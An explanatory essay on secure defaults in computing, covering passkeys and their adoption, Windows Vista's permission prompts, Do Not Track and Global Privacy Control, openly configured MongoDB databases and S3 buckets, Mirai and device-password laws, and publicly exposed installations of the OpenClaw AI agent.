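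In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification (2SV) automatically, starting with accounts that were already suitably set up. Kim reports in *Making you safer with 2SV* (2022) that Google had enrolled over 150 million people this way and required 2SV for two million YouTube creators. As with automatic enrolment in pensions, far more people took part once they did not have to sign up. Kim, who directed account security at Google, adds that account compromises fell by 50% among those users.

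It is unclear what comparison that 50% is based on. Kim seems to compare the same people before and after enrolment. If so, a change in the number of attacks could explain part of the fall. But SC Media reported that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. Google did not choose the accounts at random, so their owners may already have been more careful than average. Kim also doesn't say how many people later turned the second step off.

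The second step also slows sign-in, and it does not stop every phishing attack. A fake site can collect the password and then the code, and pass both to the real site before the code expires.

### How a passkey works

When Ana creates a passkey for her bank, her phone generates a key pair for the bank's web address. The bank stores the public key, and the phone stores the private key with the address. According to Honest VPN Guide's *Passkeys Explained* (2026), the private key can stay on one device, or a password manager can copy it in encrypted form to the user's other devices, which makes it a synced passkey.

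Each time Ana signs in:

1. The bank sends a challenge, a random value that it uses only once.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address of the open page.
3. Ana unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone checks this itself and does not send it to the bank.
4. The phone uses the private key to sign a message that covers the challenge and the page's address.
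5. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose a fake email takes Ana to `riverbank-login.example` instead of `riverbank.example`. The browser finds no passkey for the fake address, so Ana has nothing to approve. The criminals can relay a real challenge from the bank, as they would a code, but the browser still won't use the bank's passkey on their page. Even if faulty software signed the challenge, the signed message would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. Replaying a recording of an earlier sign-in fails too, because the bank sends a new challenge each time. Someone who steals the bank's database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything.

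With a passkey, the browser compares the addresses and Ana only has to unlock her phone. She no longer has to read the address on every visit, a habit that Herley estimated would take up far more of users' time than phishing did.

The passkey protects Ana's sign-in but not everything that follows. Malicious software on her laptop could still copy the file that keeps her signed in, and an attacker could use that file without her passkey.

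### How many people use them

Most of the statistics come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops the standards behind passkeys. Its *Passkey Index* (2025) combines confidential figures from nine members that had each offered passkeys for one to three years: Amazon, Google, LY Corporation, Mercari, Microsoft, NTT DOCOMO, PayPal, Target and TikTok. Its *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports an online survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly sign in to websites or apps.

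Two other sources help check these figures. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports data from Dashlane, which sells a password manager. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) used an automated browser to look for passkey support on the 100,000 most popular websites.

| What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a passkey, at nine large companies | 36% | FIDO Alliance, 2025 |
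| Sign-ins with a passkey, at the same companies | 26% | FIDO Alliance, 2025 |
| People who say they have at least one passkey | 75% | FIDO Alliance, 2026 |
| People who say they use passkeys whenever possible or most of the time | 49% | FIDO Alliance, 2026 |
| Dashlane users who store at least one passkey in it | 57% | Muncaster, 2026 |
| Sign-ins with a passkey at Google, PayPal, Amazon and eBay, in Dashlane's data | 28%, 18%, 17% and 8% | Muncaster, 2026 |
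| Popular websites that support passkeys | 11.3% | *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, 2026 |

The sign-in figures are the most useful, because a passkey doesn't protect people who still sign in with a password. If accounts with and without passkeys were equally active, the nine companies' figures would mean that people with a passkey used it for about 72% of their sign-ins (26 divided by 36). The true share is probably lower, since people who set up a passkey are likely to sign in more often than people who don't.

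People may also overstate their passkey use in a survey, or confuse a passkey with unlocking an app by fingerprint. Dashlane's lower figure of 57% does not establish that they did, because its users may keep other passkeys with Apple or Google. The survey covered only ten countries and left out anyone who rarely goes online, yet Shamas (2026), the FIDO Alliance's marketing chief, describes the 49% as "nearly half the world's population".

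In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated from public and internal data that 5 billion passkeys were in use. One person may have dozens, so this is not a count of people. 9to5Mac cites the alliance's figure of more than 15 billion accounts that could sign in with a passkey. Even if every passkey belonged to a different account, at most about a third of those accounts would have one.

### Whether passkeys are easier

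At the nine companies, 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Passkeys also seem to save people time, unlike most security advice, which takes time to follow. A passkey sign-in took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 seconds for traditional two-step methods, a difference of about 2.3 hours a year for someone who signs in once a day.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. They include texted codes and signing in through Google or Apple, and the index gives no separate figure for passwords that the browser fills in. People also tend to use passkeys on their own phones, and use other methods when they have a new laptop or have lost a device. Those sign-ins would be slower and fail more often whatever the method. The nine companies chose to take part, so others may have had worse results.

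*SSH-Passkeys* (2025) is a controlled comparison of passkeys and ordinary SSH keys for a different task, signing in to a remote server with SSH, a tool that programmers use. Eighteen of 20 people succeeded with passkeys, compared with 2 of 20 with ordinary SSH keys. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, passkeys averaged 78.9 and SSH keys 52.6. When asked whether they had succeeded, 80% of the passkey group answered correctly but only 30% of the SSH key group did, so some people wrongly believed they were secure.

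Both groups relied on key pairs, but people with SSH keys had to create and install them by hand. The experiment therefore supports automating that setup, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. It can't show how much easier a passkey is than a password on a shopping site.

### Each website has to add support

A hosting company could turn on HTTPS for a million customers without involving them, but sign-in is usually part of a site's own software, so the site's developers have to add passkeys themselves or rely on an outside service. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* found that support is concentrated among the most popular sites and often depends on outside services. Still, it found passkey support on 11.3% of the sites it examined, which is 62 times as many sites as the largest directory compiled by hand lists.

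Some large companies have also been slow to offer passkeys. In June 2026 Scott Helme launched a website to embarrass them. According to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026), the site listed one in four major apps and services as lacking passkeys, including Netflix and Spotify. Instagram offered them only through a linked Facebook account.

Sites that support passkeys do not always implement them well. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons examined 111 websites in early 2025 and found that the steps for finding, creating and removing a passkey varied widely. *The State of Passkeys* reports a security test of 103 sites that found critical flaws on 18 of them. These flaws could let an attacker take over an account, delete its passkeys or lock its owner out. Fifty-three sites had at least one serious flaw. Even when the cryptography is sound, a site can skip a check,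 such as whether the returned challenge is the one it just sent. Google's approach to unsafe HTML would help here. A few experts would write the checks once, and every site would use their code.

### From an offer to a default

Lack of awareness does not seem to be the main obstacle to passkey adoption. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of security professionals in which 87% knew about passkeys, but 43% still used a password to sign in at work. Yubico and Okta, which both sell sign-in products, ran the survey. Companies have raised adoption mainly by changing the sign-in process.

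Many sites now offer to create a passkey just after someone signs in with a password. The timing is convenient because the site has just checked who the person is and doesn't have to send them to a settings page. But Honest VPN Guide notes that people can easily tap "Not now" when nobody has explained what a passkey is. In the FIDO Alliance's 2026 survey, just under half of people said they usually accept such offers.

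Automatic creation sets up a passkey without first asking the user. Since 2024, Apple's software has let a site request a passkey in the background after the password manager fills in a password. The device creates the passkey and then notifies the user. The password still works, so a user who misses the notice can sign in as before, and the next sign-in can use the passkey.

In May 2025 Microsoft began setting up new consumer accounts without a password. It also changed its sign-in page to offer the best method already set up on the account, instead of a choice between a password and a code. Microsoft said the second change reduced password use by more than 20% in its experiments. As with Chrome's blue button, people tend to take the option the page presents first. Microsoft was evaluating its own change, but it measured what people did at sign-in, which is better evidence than a survey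 of what they prefer.

Most services still treat passkeys as optional. *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the British government's sign-in service is offering them to more than 23 million users as an alternative to passwords. Users who ignore the offer can keep signing in with their password, and anyone who has stolen that password can still use it.

### When the password still works

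Suppose Ana's bank accepts either her passkey or her password with a texted code. A fake site can't use the passkey, so it tells her that passkeys are unavailable and asks for her password and code instead. This is a downgrade attack, in which the attacker persuades someone to use a weaker method. As long as the bank accepts the password, having a passkey doesn't protect Ana from this attack.

*Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022) describes an experiment in which Enis Ulqinaku and colleagues tried this attack on people who used security keys, small devices that work much like passkeys. 55% fell for the simulated attack, and another 35% might have done so in practice. People may be less careful in an experiment than with their own money, but the attack clearly can work. In 2021, every site in the top 100 that supported FIDO2, the standard passkeys build on, also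 accepted another sign-in method.

Ana still gains something from her passkey. If she hasn't typed her bank password for a year, a sudden request for it may make her suspicious, or she may have forgotten the password and be unable to give it away. The bank could also treat a password sign-in as unusual and check it more closely. Unlike the passkey itself, these benefits depend on Ana's memory and the bank's judgement.

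A reset link creates the same problem even on a site with no password. If the bank emails a link to anyone who reports a lost passkey, an attacker who controls Ana's email can get into her bank account. Her email provider may allow account resets by text message, and criminals sometimes persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number to them. An attacker who did this could reset her email account and then use it to get into her bank account.

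An attacker who gets in with the password can also add their own passkey, which may keep working after Ana changes the password. To remove it, she has to find the list of passkeys in her settings and recognise that one isn't hers.

### Getting back into an account

Removing every fallback would close these routes, but it would also lock out people who lose their devices. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on web sign-in, found that users repeatedly worried about losing their accounts. In many of those studies, losing the device meant losing the account, because passkeys could not yet sync between devices. Today, someone who loses a phone can usually recover synced passkeys by signing in to their password manager, such as Apple's or Google's, on a new phone.

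That does not help someone who loses every device and also forgets the password to the account that holds the passkeys. For this case, *SoK* favours recovery contacts, people the owner chooses in advance who can each provide a code to restore access. It describes this as the only method that works dependably after such a loss. But a contact can be tricked into giving the code to the wrong person, and someone who chose a partner as a contact may not want them to have it after a separation.

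*Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication* (2021) compared 12 account recovery methods but did not test them with users. Some of the methods relied on passwords, which brings back the weakness that passkeys remove. The FIDO Alliance had recommended registering a second device, but a 2022 position paper dismissed this as neither practical nor cost-effective. That objection is weaker now that a passkey can sync between a phone and a laptop that someone already owns.

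Employers are more optimistic. In the alliance's 2026 survey of 1,400 decision-makers, 89% were confident that they could restore an employee's access after a lost passkey, and about half of those relied on an administrator to do it. But confidence doesn't reliably show how well an organization performs. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* describes another survey, of 500 IT and security decision-makers, in which 94% were confident that they could revoke a departing employee's access within 24 hours. More than 170 of them had experienced delays or failures in the previous two years.

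An administrator can also restore access for the wrong person. In 2023, attackers reportedly got into the systems of the casino company MGM Resorts after impersonating an employee in a call to its help desk. A company that replaces passwords with passkeys but still resets accounts over the phone is still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

### Shared devices and platform companies

Passkeys suit someone who has their own phone. In a hospital, several nurses may share one computer, and signing in with a passkey stored on it would require some way to tell them apart. Among organisations with technical obstacles to passkeys, 39% told the FIDO Alliance that shared devices were one of those obstacles. At home, anyone who knows the PIN of a family tablet may be able to use the passkeys on it, including the one for the bank.

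Most people also depend on a large company to store their passkeys. *Yep, Passkeys Still Have Problems* (2025) argues that passkeys replace something people know with something they must trust but can't inspect. People who let a browser save their passwords already place similar trust in its maker. But they can look up a saved password and write it down, which they can't do with a passkey.

In *Passkeys are a trap. Do not use them*, the pseudonymous writer The Hack (2026) argues that websites could gradually take away people's control over their own passkeys, for example by refusing those from password managers they had not approved. The writer also notes that the FIDO Alliance has no consumer advocacy groups among its members. The concern about who sets the rules is reasonable, as it was with browser makers. But passkeys resist phishing because users give up some control. If people could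 read a passkey out to a relative, they could also be tricked into reading it out to a criminal.

Letting users move passkeys between password managers would reduce this dependence without making the passkeys readable. At first, someone who changed managers often had to create a new passkey on every site. The FIDO Alliance has since developed a standard for transferring passkeys in encrypted form between managers that both support it. Apple added support in 2025.

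Employers may not welcome synced passkeys. In the same survey question, 39% listed the risk of people exporting them as an obstacle. An employer can instead require passkeys that never leave one device, but an employee who loses that device then has to contact the help desk. Half of the organisations that had begun using passkeys used both types.

### Why few workplaces have finished

Biometric Update reports on a survey of 500 decision-makers by the FIDO Alliance and HID, a company that sells identity products. By June 2026, 93% of the respondents' organisations had taken some step towards passkeys, but only 13% had deployed them at scale. In the alliance's larger survey, from April, 68% of organisations had deployed passkeys or were deploying or testing them. However, 57% said that employees still mostly signed in with a password, alone or with a second step, and only 30% said that employees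 mostly used passkeys.

An employer can require its staff to use passkeys, which a shop can't easily do with its customers. But staff may use dozens of programs from different suppliers, some of them too old to support passkeys. The most common obstacle in the April survey was compatibility with such systems, at 38%, followed by getting a budget approved, at 35%. If one old payroll program still needs a password, the company has to keep its password reset process and the help desk that runs it.

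Dashlane wants more companies to make passkeys the default, begin removing passwords and set a deadline. Muncaster reports that few have done so, but LY Corporation has announced a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan users. A deadline is easier to justify once nearly everyone has a working passkey and a safe way to replace it. LY Corporation would need to publish how many people it locks out and how many fewer accounts criminals take over for others to judge whether it chose the right time.

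## Two defaults that failed: Vista's permission prompts and Do Not Track

Some protections have failed even though they were on by default, so low uptake can't explain their failure. In 2007 Windows Vista began asking for permission before a program changed important parts of the computer, and people approved about nine requests in ten. In 2012 Internet Explorer 10 began asking websites not to track its users, and advertisers announced that they did not have to comply.

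### What triggered a prompt in Vista

The first account on a Windows computer was an administrator account, which can change anything on the machine. *User Account Control*, an October 2008 article by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reports that it was the only account on 75% of machines. Every program the owner opened had administrator rights, and so did any malware. Windows had offered limited accounts since the 1990s, but Microsoft's own *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes working in one as an experience that "often ranged from painful to useless". Many programs did not run properly in a limited account because their makers assumed everybody was an administrator.

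User Account Control (UAC) gave an administrator two security tokens, which are records of what an account may do. Programs normally ran with the weaker token, which had the rights of a limited account. If a program needed full rights, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Vista dimmed the screen and asked for approval. Other programs could not imitate the prompt on the dimmed screen. An administrator only had to click, but someone with a limited account had to enter an administrator's password, so parents and employers could control what went onto a machine.

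Microsoft collected figures from customers who had agreed to share usage data. Fathi compares Vista's early months with 2008, after an update called Service Pack 1:

| Measure | Early Vista | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows' own components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
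| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

A session lasted from logon to logoff, or 24 hours. Even at the lower rate, someone who used the computer every day would have seen prompts on two or three days a week, whereas Chrome's median user sees fewer than one HTTP warning a week. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. Downloading a program in Internet Explorer often produced two in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

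Prompts were also unevenly spread. In a talk reported in CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008), David Cross, who had worked on UAC, said that 66% of sessions had no prompts. But people install programs and change settings mostly when a computer is new, so many owners saw the most prompts in their first week with Vista.

### What the approval rate shows

Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most prompts came from things users had just asked the computer to do. If one prompt in a thousand came from malware, a perfectly careful person would reject that one and approve all the others, for an approval rate of 99.9%.

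Better evidence comes from asking people what they had approved. In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010), by Sara Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov of the University of British Columbia, similarly found that 69% of its 45 participants did not use UAC correctly. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% did not know the benefits of a limited account or the risks of an administrator one. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but it is hard to see how people could judge a request for administrator rights without knowing what those rights allow.

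According to Cross, 88% of Vista users kept UAC on, though Fathi concedes that the setting was hard to find. UAC was therefore very successful as a default. But its protection depended on users making a fresh decision at every prompt, and a default can't make people read the prompts.

### Whether the prompts improved other companies' software

Microsoft had a second purpose for UAC. "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users," Cross told his audience. The annoyance was meant to discourage people from running as administrators and push software makers to stop requiring administrator rights. If a program caused a prompt every time it opened, users would complain to its maker, whereas before Vista the same program had inconvenienced almost nobody.

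The main evidence is the 78% fall in the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since people install less software as their computers age, but Vista was also gaining users, which should have added unfamiliar programs to the count. The list of the 50 most frequent causes also supports Microsoft. Other companies' entries fell from 33 to 21, while Windows components rose from 17 to 29 even though Service Pack 1 had removed some of Windows' own prompts. Fewer installations could also explain part of that change, but probably not all of it.

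This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, drawn from browser warnings, that designers should make the secure path easy before they interrupt anyone. Vista's users behaved as the hypothesis predicts, but many software makers changed their programs after the interruptions had begun. The change was often easy, such as saving a program's settings in the user's own folder instead of a system folder, so UAC does not show that prompts can force developers to make difficult changes. It does show that annoying users can put pressure on developers, though those users had to put up with the interruptions and may have learned to click "continue".

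### What Windows 7 changed

Vista users could have all the permission prompts or none. Windows 7, released in 2009, offered four levels, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. The new default asked for permission when a program tried to change the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* says Windows 7 also merged some duplicate prompts, including those for installing programs from Internet Explorer. Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. Microsoft also rewrote the prompts. In its tests of the new ones, 83% of participants could explain why a prompt had appeared, compared with 13% earlier.

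Microsoft compared the new default with Vista's rule in two groups of people using an early version of Windows 7. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reported in early 2009 that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. That happened in 1 session in 6.7 with Vista's rule and 1 in 24 with the new default. Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the groups in how much malware reached their machines.

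That result compares more prompts with fewer, so it doesn't mean UAC was useless. It also counts only the malware Microsoft's scanner removed, and DeVaan gives no group sizes, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But a plausible reason for the result is that clever malware avoids any action that would cause a prompt, and DeVaan writes that UAC "is not a security boundary".

Readers of DeVaan's post pointed out a flaw in the test version. Under the new default, the programs that UAC was meant to restrain could quietly turn it off, because Windows treated this as the user changing an ordinary setting. Microsoft soon added a prompt for that one change, and few people would ever see it.

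### Do Not Track

An advertising company whose code appears on many websites can follow a person from one to the next. Do Not Track let users object by having their browser add the line `DNT: 1` to every request, which meant that they preferred not to be tracked. A value of 0 meant that the user allowed tracking, and sending nothing meant that the user had expressed no preference. Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome all added the option in 2011 and 2012.

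The Do Not Track signal did not block anything. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final text from the W3C, the web's standards body, defines how a browser sends the preference and how a site may reply, but not what the site must do about it.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Lynch (2012), the company's chief privacy officer, explained that people setting up Windows 8 would choose between "Express Settings", which turned the signal on along with other recommended options, and "Customize", where they could turn it off. A prominent notice on the screen would tell them this. ClickZ's *Microsoft Do Not Track Move Stuns Privacy Partners* reports that some supporters of Do Not Track criticised the decision, including privacy advocates and Mozilla, which had been the first to add the signal to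 a browser. Microsoft's own advertising network did not honour the signal at the time.

The Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of trade associations representing more than 5,000 companies, responded that October. Its *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* argued that an automatic signal reflected "browser-manufacturer choice", not the user's choice. The Alliance's members did not have to honour the signal, and nobody would penalise them for ignoring it.

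This argument has some merit, since someone who clicks "Express Settings" wants to finish setting up a computer and may have no view on advertising. But someone who never opens the settings may have no view either, and advertisers tracked that person without asking for proof of a deliberate choice. The alliance preferred its own opt-out website, which about a million people, well under 1% of American adults, had used since 2010. Honouring a default in what was then the world's most popular browser would have cost advertisers far more than honouring so few requests, and that probably mattered at least as much as the principle.

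The default also made the signal less informative. Suppose 10 of every 100 people would turn on Do Not Track deliberately, and the default raises the number sending it to 95. A website receives 95 identical signals and can't tell which 10 were deliberate. If it ignores them all, it ignores the choice those 10 people made. Fielding and Singer therefore require a general-purpose browser to leave the signal unset until the user chooses, though they count installing a browser called "SuperDoNotTrack" as a choice.

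In April 2015 Microsoft (2015) stopped turning the signal on by default, so that websites could no longer use the default as a reason to ignore it. The change accidentally tested the advertisers' argument. If the default had been the main obstacle, companies should have begun to honour the signal after the change. But in January 2019 the W3C's working group ended its work because too few companies had adopted the standard and there was no sign that more would. The default had given advertisers a good excuse to ignore the signal, but they had little reason to give up the data even without that excuse.

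### Requests and enforced settings

Chrome's HTTP warning also burdens someone other than the user, since a site that stays on HTTP may lose visitors. But Chrome does not need the site's agreement, because it controls whether the page loads. Safari and Firefox likewise did not need advertisers' agreement when they later blocked tracking cookies by default. Advertisers could defeat Do Not Track by carrying on as before, but when their cookies are blocked they have to look for another way to recognise the user, which takes effort and may fail.

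Some protections can't work this way, because the browser has no control over data once a company holds it. A shop can sell its customer list without sending anything through the customer's browser. Customers then depend on the shop's goodwill unless somebody else can punish the shop.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes a one-bit signal that tells every site not to sell or share the visitor's personal information. But a business that sells or shares such information and is covered by California's privacy law must obey the signal or face penalties.

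*Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, sets out what this would involve under its latest amendments. Suppose Ana has an account with an online shop, and her settings allow it to sell her data. If she signs in with the signal on, the shop must stop selling data linked to her browser and her account, including any it sells offline. It may ask her to consent to the sale, but must obey the signal unless she agrees. If she later signs in on a phone that doesn't send the signal, the shop can't treat its absence as permission.

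The regulator has begun to fine companies that ignore the signal. Smalley (2026), in *California fines Hertz $1.5 million for breaking state data privacy law*, reports that Hertz agreed in November 2026 to pay $1.55 million, partly for failing to process the signal, and to test its systems every quarter. The vehicle maker Polaris settled for $910,986. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, writes that ignored browser signals were part of that case, and that the regulator observed that clicking "Decline All" on the company's site set off a Meta tracker.

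Many companies still seem willing to take the risk. Rijo cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Ignoring the signal isn't always illegal, because the duty covers only businesses that sell or share data. But a legal duty is weaker than a browser that blocks the tracker itself, because a company can weigh the fine and its chance of being caught against the value of the data.

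People also have to find the signal before they can use it. From 1 January 2027, California's *Civil Code section 1798.136* will require every browser to include one that is easy to find and configure. The law may also make it easier for people across the country to protect their data, according to The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025). On 4 December 2026, the state's regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), opened a formal consultation on amendments to the related rules for businesses. The amendments would explicitly name GPC and require businesses to honour the signal before they start tracking. Comments close on 20 January 2027, the day of a public hearing.

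Websites had no duty to obey the Do Not Track signal that Internet Explorer 10 sent by default. California will impose that duty, but its browser law does not require the signal to be on by default. Most people will probably leave it off, as most Google users did with two-step sign-in while it was optional.

### Two conditions for a secure default

Vista's permission prompts and Do Not Track failed for nearly opposite reasons. Windows enforced the prompts, so software makers could not ignore them, but the prompts interrupted people too often, and most people could not explain what they were approving. Do Not Track never interrupted anyone, but advertisers, who would have lost money by honoring it, were free to ignore it.

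The two failures suggest that a secure default must rarely interrupt people, and that the party it disadvantages must be unable to ignore it. They can't prove that these conditions are enough, and a rare prompt will still fail if nobody understands it. They also don't show exactly how rare prompts must be. Microsoft's limit of two prompts a session is the point at which people became irritated, and they may well stop reading prompts sooner. An AI coding tool that asks before every command would exceed that limit within minutes.

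## Products that ship open: databases, connected devices and AI agent platforms

Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 10 at least came with a protection switched on. Many other products have let in almost anyone who could connect to them, because that made setup easier. Database software and internet-connected cameras did this in the 2010s, and AI agent platforms repeated much of the mistake in 2025 and 2026.

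### MongoDB and the ransom wave of 2017

MongoDB is a database program that organisations install on their own servers. Two settings largely determine who can read the data: whether the program accepts connections from anywhere on the network or only from its own machine, and whether it requires a password. For years, many installations accepted connections from anywhere without a password. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) notes that a missing administrator password, which looked like a beginner's error, was a standard configuration.

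On New Year's Day 2017, criminals began wiping these databases and leaving ransom notes. The number hijacked rose from about 200 at first to 10,500 by the end of that week and 27,000 by 9 January. Up to 99,000 may have been vulnerable. According to Krebs on Security (2017), virtually nobody who paid got the data back. Rival criminals kept replacing one another's notes, so a victim could easily pay someone who had never had the files.

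The company had already fixed the problem for some users. MongoDB records that from version 2.6, released in 2014, its official packages for the main families of Linux accepted only local connections by default. People who installed MongoDB another way still got the open setting until version 3.6, at the end of 2017, made local access the default for everyone. Bad publicity alone had not led everyone to secure their databases. Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases* describes a later wave in 2017 in which one group hit 22,000 servers.

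The new default limited who could connect but did not add a password. A ticket in MongoDB's issue tracker warned that owners could expose their data again if they followed the release notes to allow outside connections without first setting up passwords. In July 2020 ZDNet reported ransom notes on about 22,900 MongoDB databases that had no password, nearly half of all MongoDB databases reachable online. These counts used different methods, so they don't show how much the new default helped. The new default could not protect old installations or databases that owners had opened to outside connections themselves.

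### Amazon's storage buckets

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. Amazon's cloud division points out that buckets have always been private by default (AWS, 2022). Data leaked when owners granted more access than they meant to, for example by making a whole bucket public to share one file.

In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, a switch that overrides such grants. It was on by default for buckets created in the web console, but not for those created with command-line tools or customers' own programs. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the default would extend to every new bucket, and AWS's *Heads-Up* confirms that the change covered all regions by 27 April 2023. An owner who wants to publish files now has to turn the switch off and then grant access, and is unlikely to do both by accident. Existing buckets kept their old settings, so exposed ones stayed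 exposed until their owners fixed or deleted them.

MongoDB and AWS each added secure defaults to one way of setting up the product years before the others. Software that sets up servers automatically often bypasses the web console or the official package, so it can miss a default that a person would have received.

### Mirai and the laws on factory passwords

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers. It searched the internet for devices that allowed remote sign-in and tried about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that it infected about 600,000 devices at its peak. That October, attackers used the hijacked devices to flood Dyn with traffic. Many large websites relied on Dyn to translate their domain names into IP addresses, and Twitter, Netflix and other sites became hard to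 reach for hours.

The owner of a hijacked camera might never notice, because the camera kept working. Changing its password would have taken a few minutes and mostly benefited strangers. In Herley's calculation, the harm to the owner is close to zero, so almost no effort is worth the owner's time. Some owners could not change the password at all, because the maker had built it into the device's software.

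The camera makers had little reason to act either. Few shoppers will pay more for a camera because it won't be used to attack somebody else's website, and Dyn was not the makers' customer. MongoDB's sales, by contrast, were at risk, because its customers lost their own data and could choose another database. Competition won't remove a harm that neither the buyer nor the seller bears, which is the main argument for a law.

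The UK's product security regime has applied to most internet-connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. Makers can no longer give every unit the same password. Each product must have its own hard-to-guess password or require the user to choose one. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. Importers and shops have duties too, so the regulator has someone to penalise when the factory is abroad. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

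The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers software as well as hardware. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products will then need a secure default configuration and a way to reset to it. Where it suits the product, they will also have to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product.

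An inspector can check the UK's password rule by buying two of the same camera and comparing their default passwords. The EU act's "secure by default" requirement is more open to interpretation, but it also covers mistakes that a password rule would miss, such as a service that is open to the whole network for no reason. Neither law fixes the cameras people already own, and the EU act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so some free AI agents may not be covered.

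### OpenClaw on the public internet

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computer or server and message through apps such as WhatsApp. It can read email, run commands and use any accounts its owner connects. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project, and it became very popular in January 2026 under its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

Owners control the agent through a web page that, by default, opens only on the machine running the agent. Censys, which scans and indexes the internet, nevertheless found many of these pages on the public internet by searching for their title. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that daily scans of the whole internet by the security company Bitsight found more than 30,000 different instances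 between 27 January and 8 February.

Bitsight may have missed many OpenClaw instances because it checked only the default port, the numbered channel on which the program accepts connections. Fewer than half of the 17,470 instances found in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* used that port. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that another company, SecurityScorecard, counted over 40,000 instances, and *ASTELD* (2026) cites a count of about 500,000 for late March.

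These figures count instances that strangers could find, including many they could not use. Censys found that most required an access token, a secret string that works like a password. Of the 500,000 instances that *ASTELD* cites, about 15,000, or 3%, were directly open to known attacks. But a hijacked agent is worth much more to a criminal than a hijacked camera, because the agent may have access to its owner's email, files and accounts.

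SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default setting, which it found accepted connections from any network, according to Techzine. Censys and OpenClaw's own documentation, however, describe a default that accepts only local connections. The disagreement may come from containers (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run), for which OpenClaw's documentation does give an open default. But *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 98.6% of instances on cloud or hosting networks, which suggests that most owners had deliberately put the agent on a rented server.

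According to Cruz, people undid the local-only default because they wanted to reach the agent from anywhere, and online influencers recommended renting a server. The secure way to reach the agent remotely was through a private network, which most people had never set up. Someone who opened the control page over plain HTTP got an error message that listed the secure options and named a setting that relaxed the check. Changing that setting was one of the two workarounds Cruz saw most often. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

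### What OpenClaw's developers changed

The first release under the name OpenClaw, on 30 January, removed the option to run without authentication. Bitsight kept finding new installations of the previous version, which still offered that option.

By October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, setup created a token automatically, even for local use. OpenClaw would not start in a form that other machines could reach unless the owner had configured authentication, and it rejected blank passwords and example credentials copied from its documentation. The page still mentions a mode without authentication, so that option seems to survive in some form, though OpenClaw rejects at least some outside connections in that mode. Linking network access to authentication avoids the weakness of MongoDB's 2017 default, which let an owner expose a database by changing one setting.

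OpenClaw's developers also removed a common reason for the workaround. In early 2026 the control page could identify a browser only over HTTPS or on the same machine. The page now does the necessary cryptography itself, so identification also works over plain HTTP, although HTTPS is still safer. In May, the documentation still offered an emergency override that turned identification off, and described it as a severe downgrade, but by October the override had no effect. Many of the remaining risky overrides have names that begin with "dangerously", as in React, and a built-in audit flags any that are in use.

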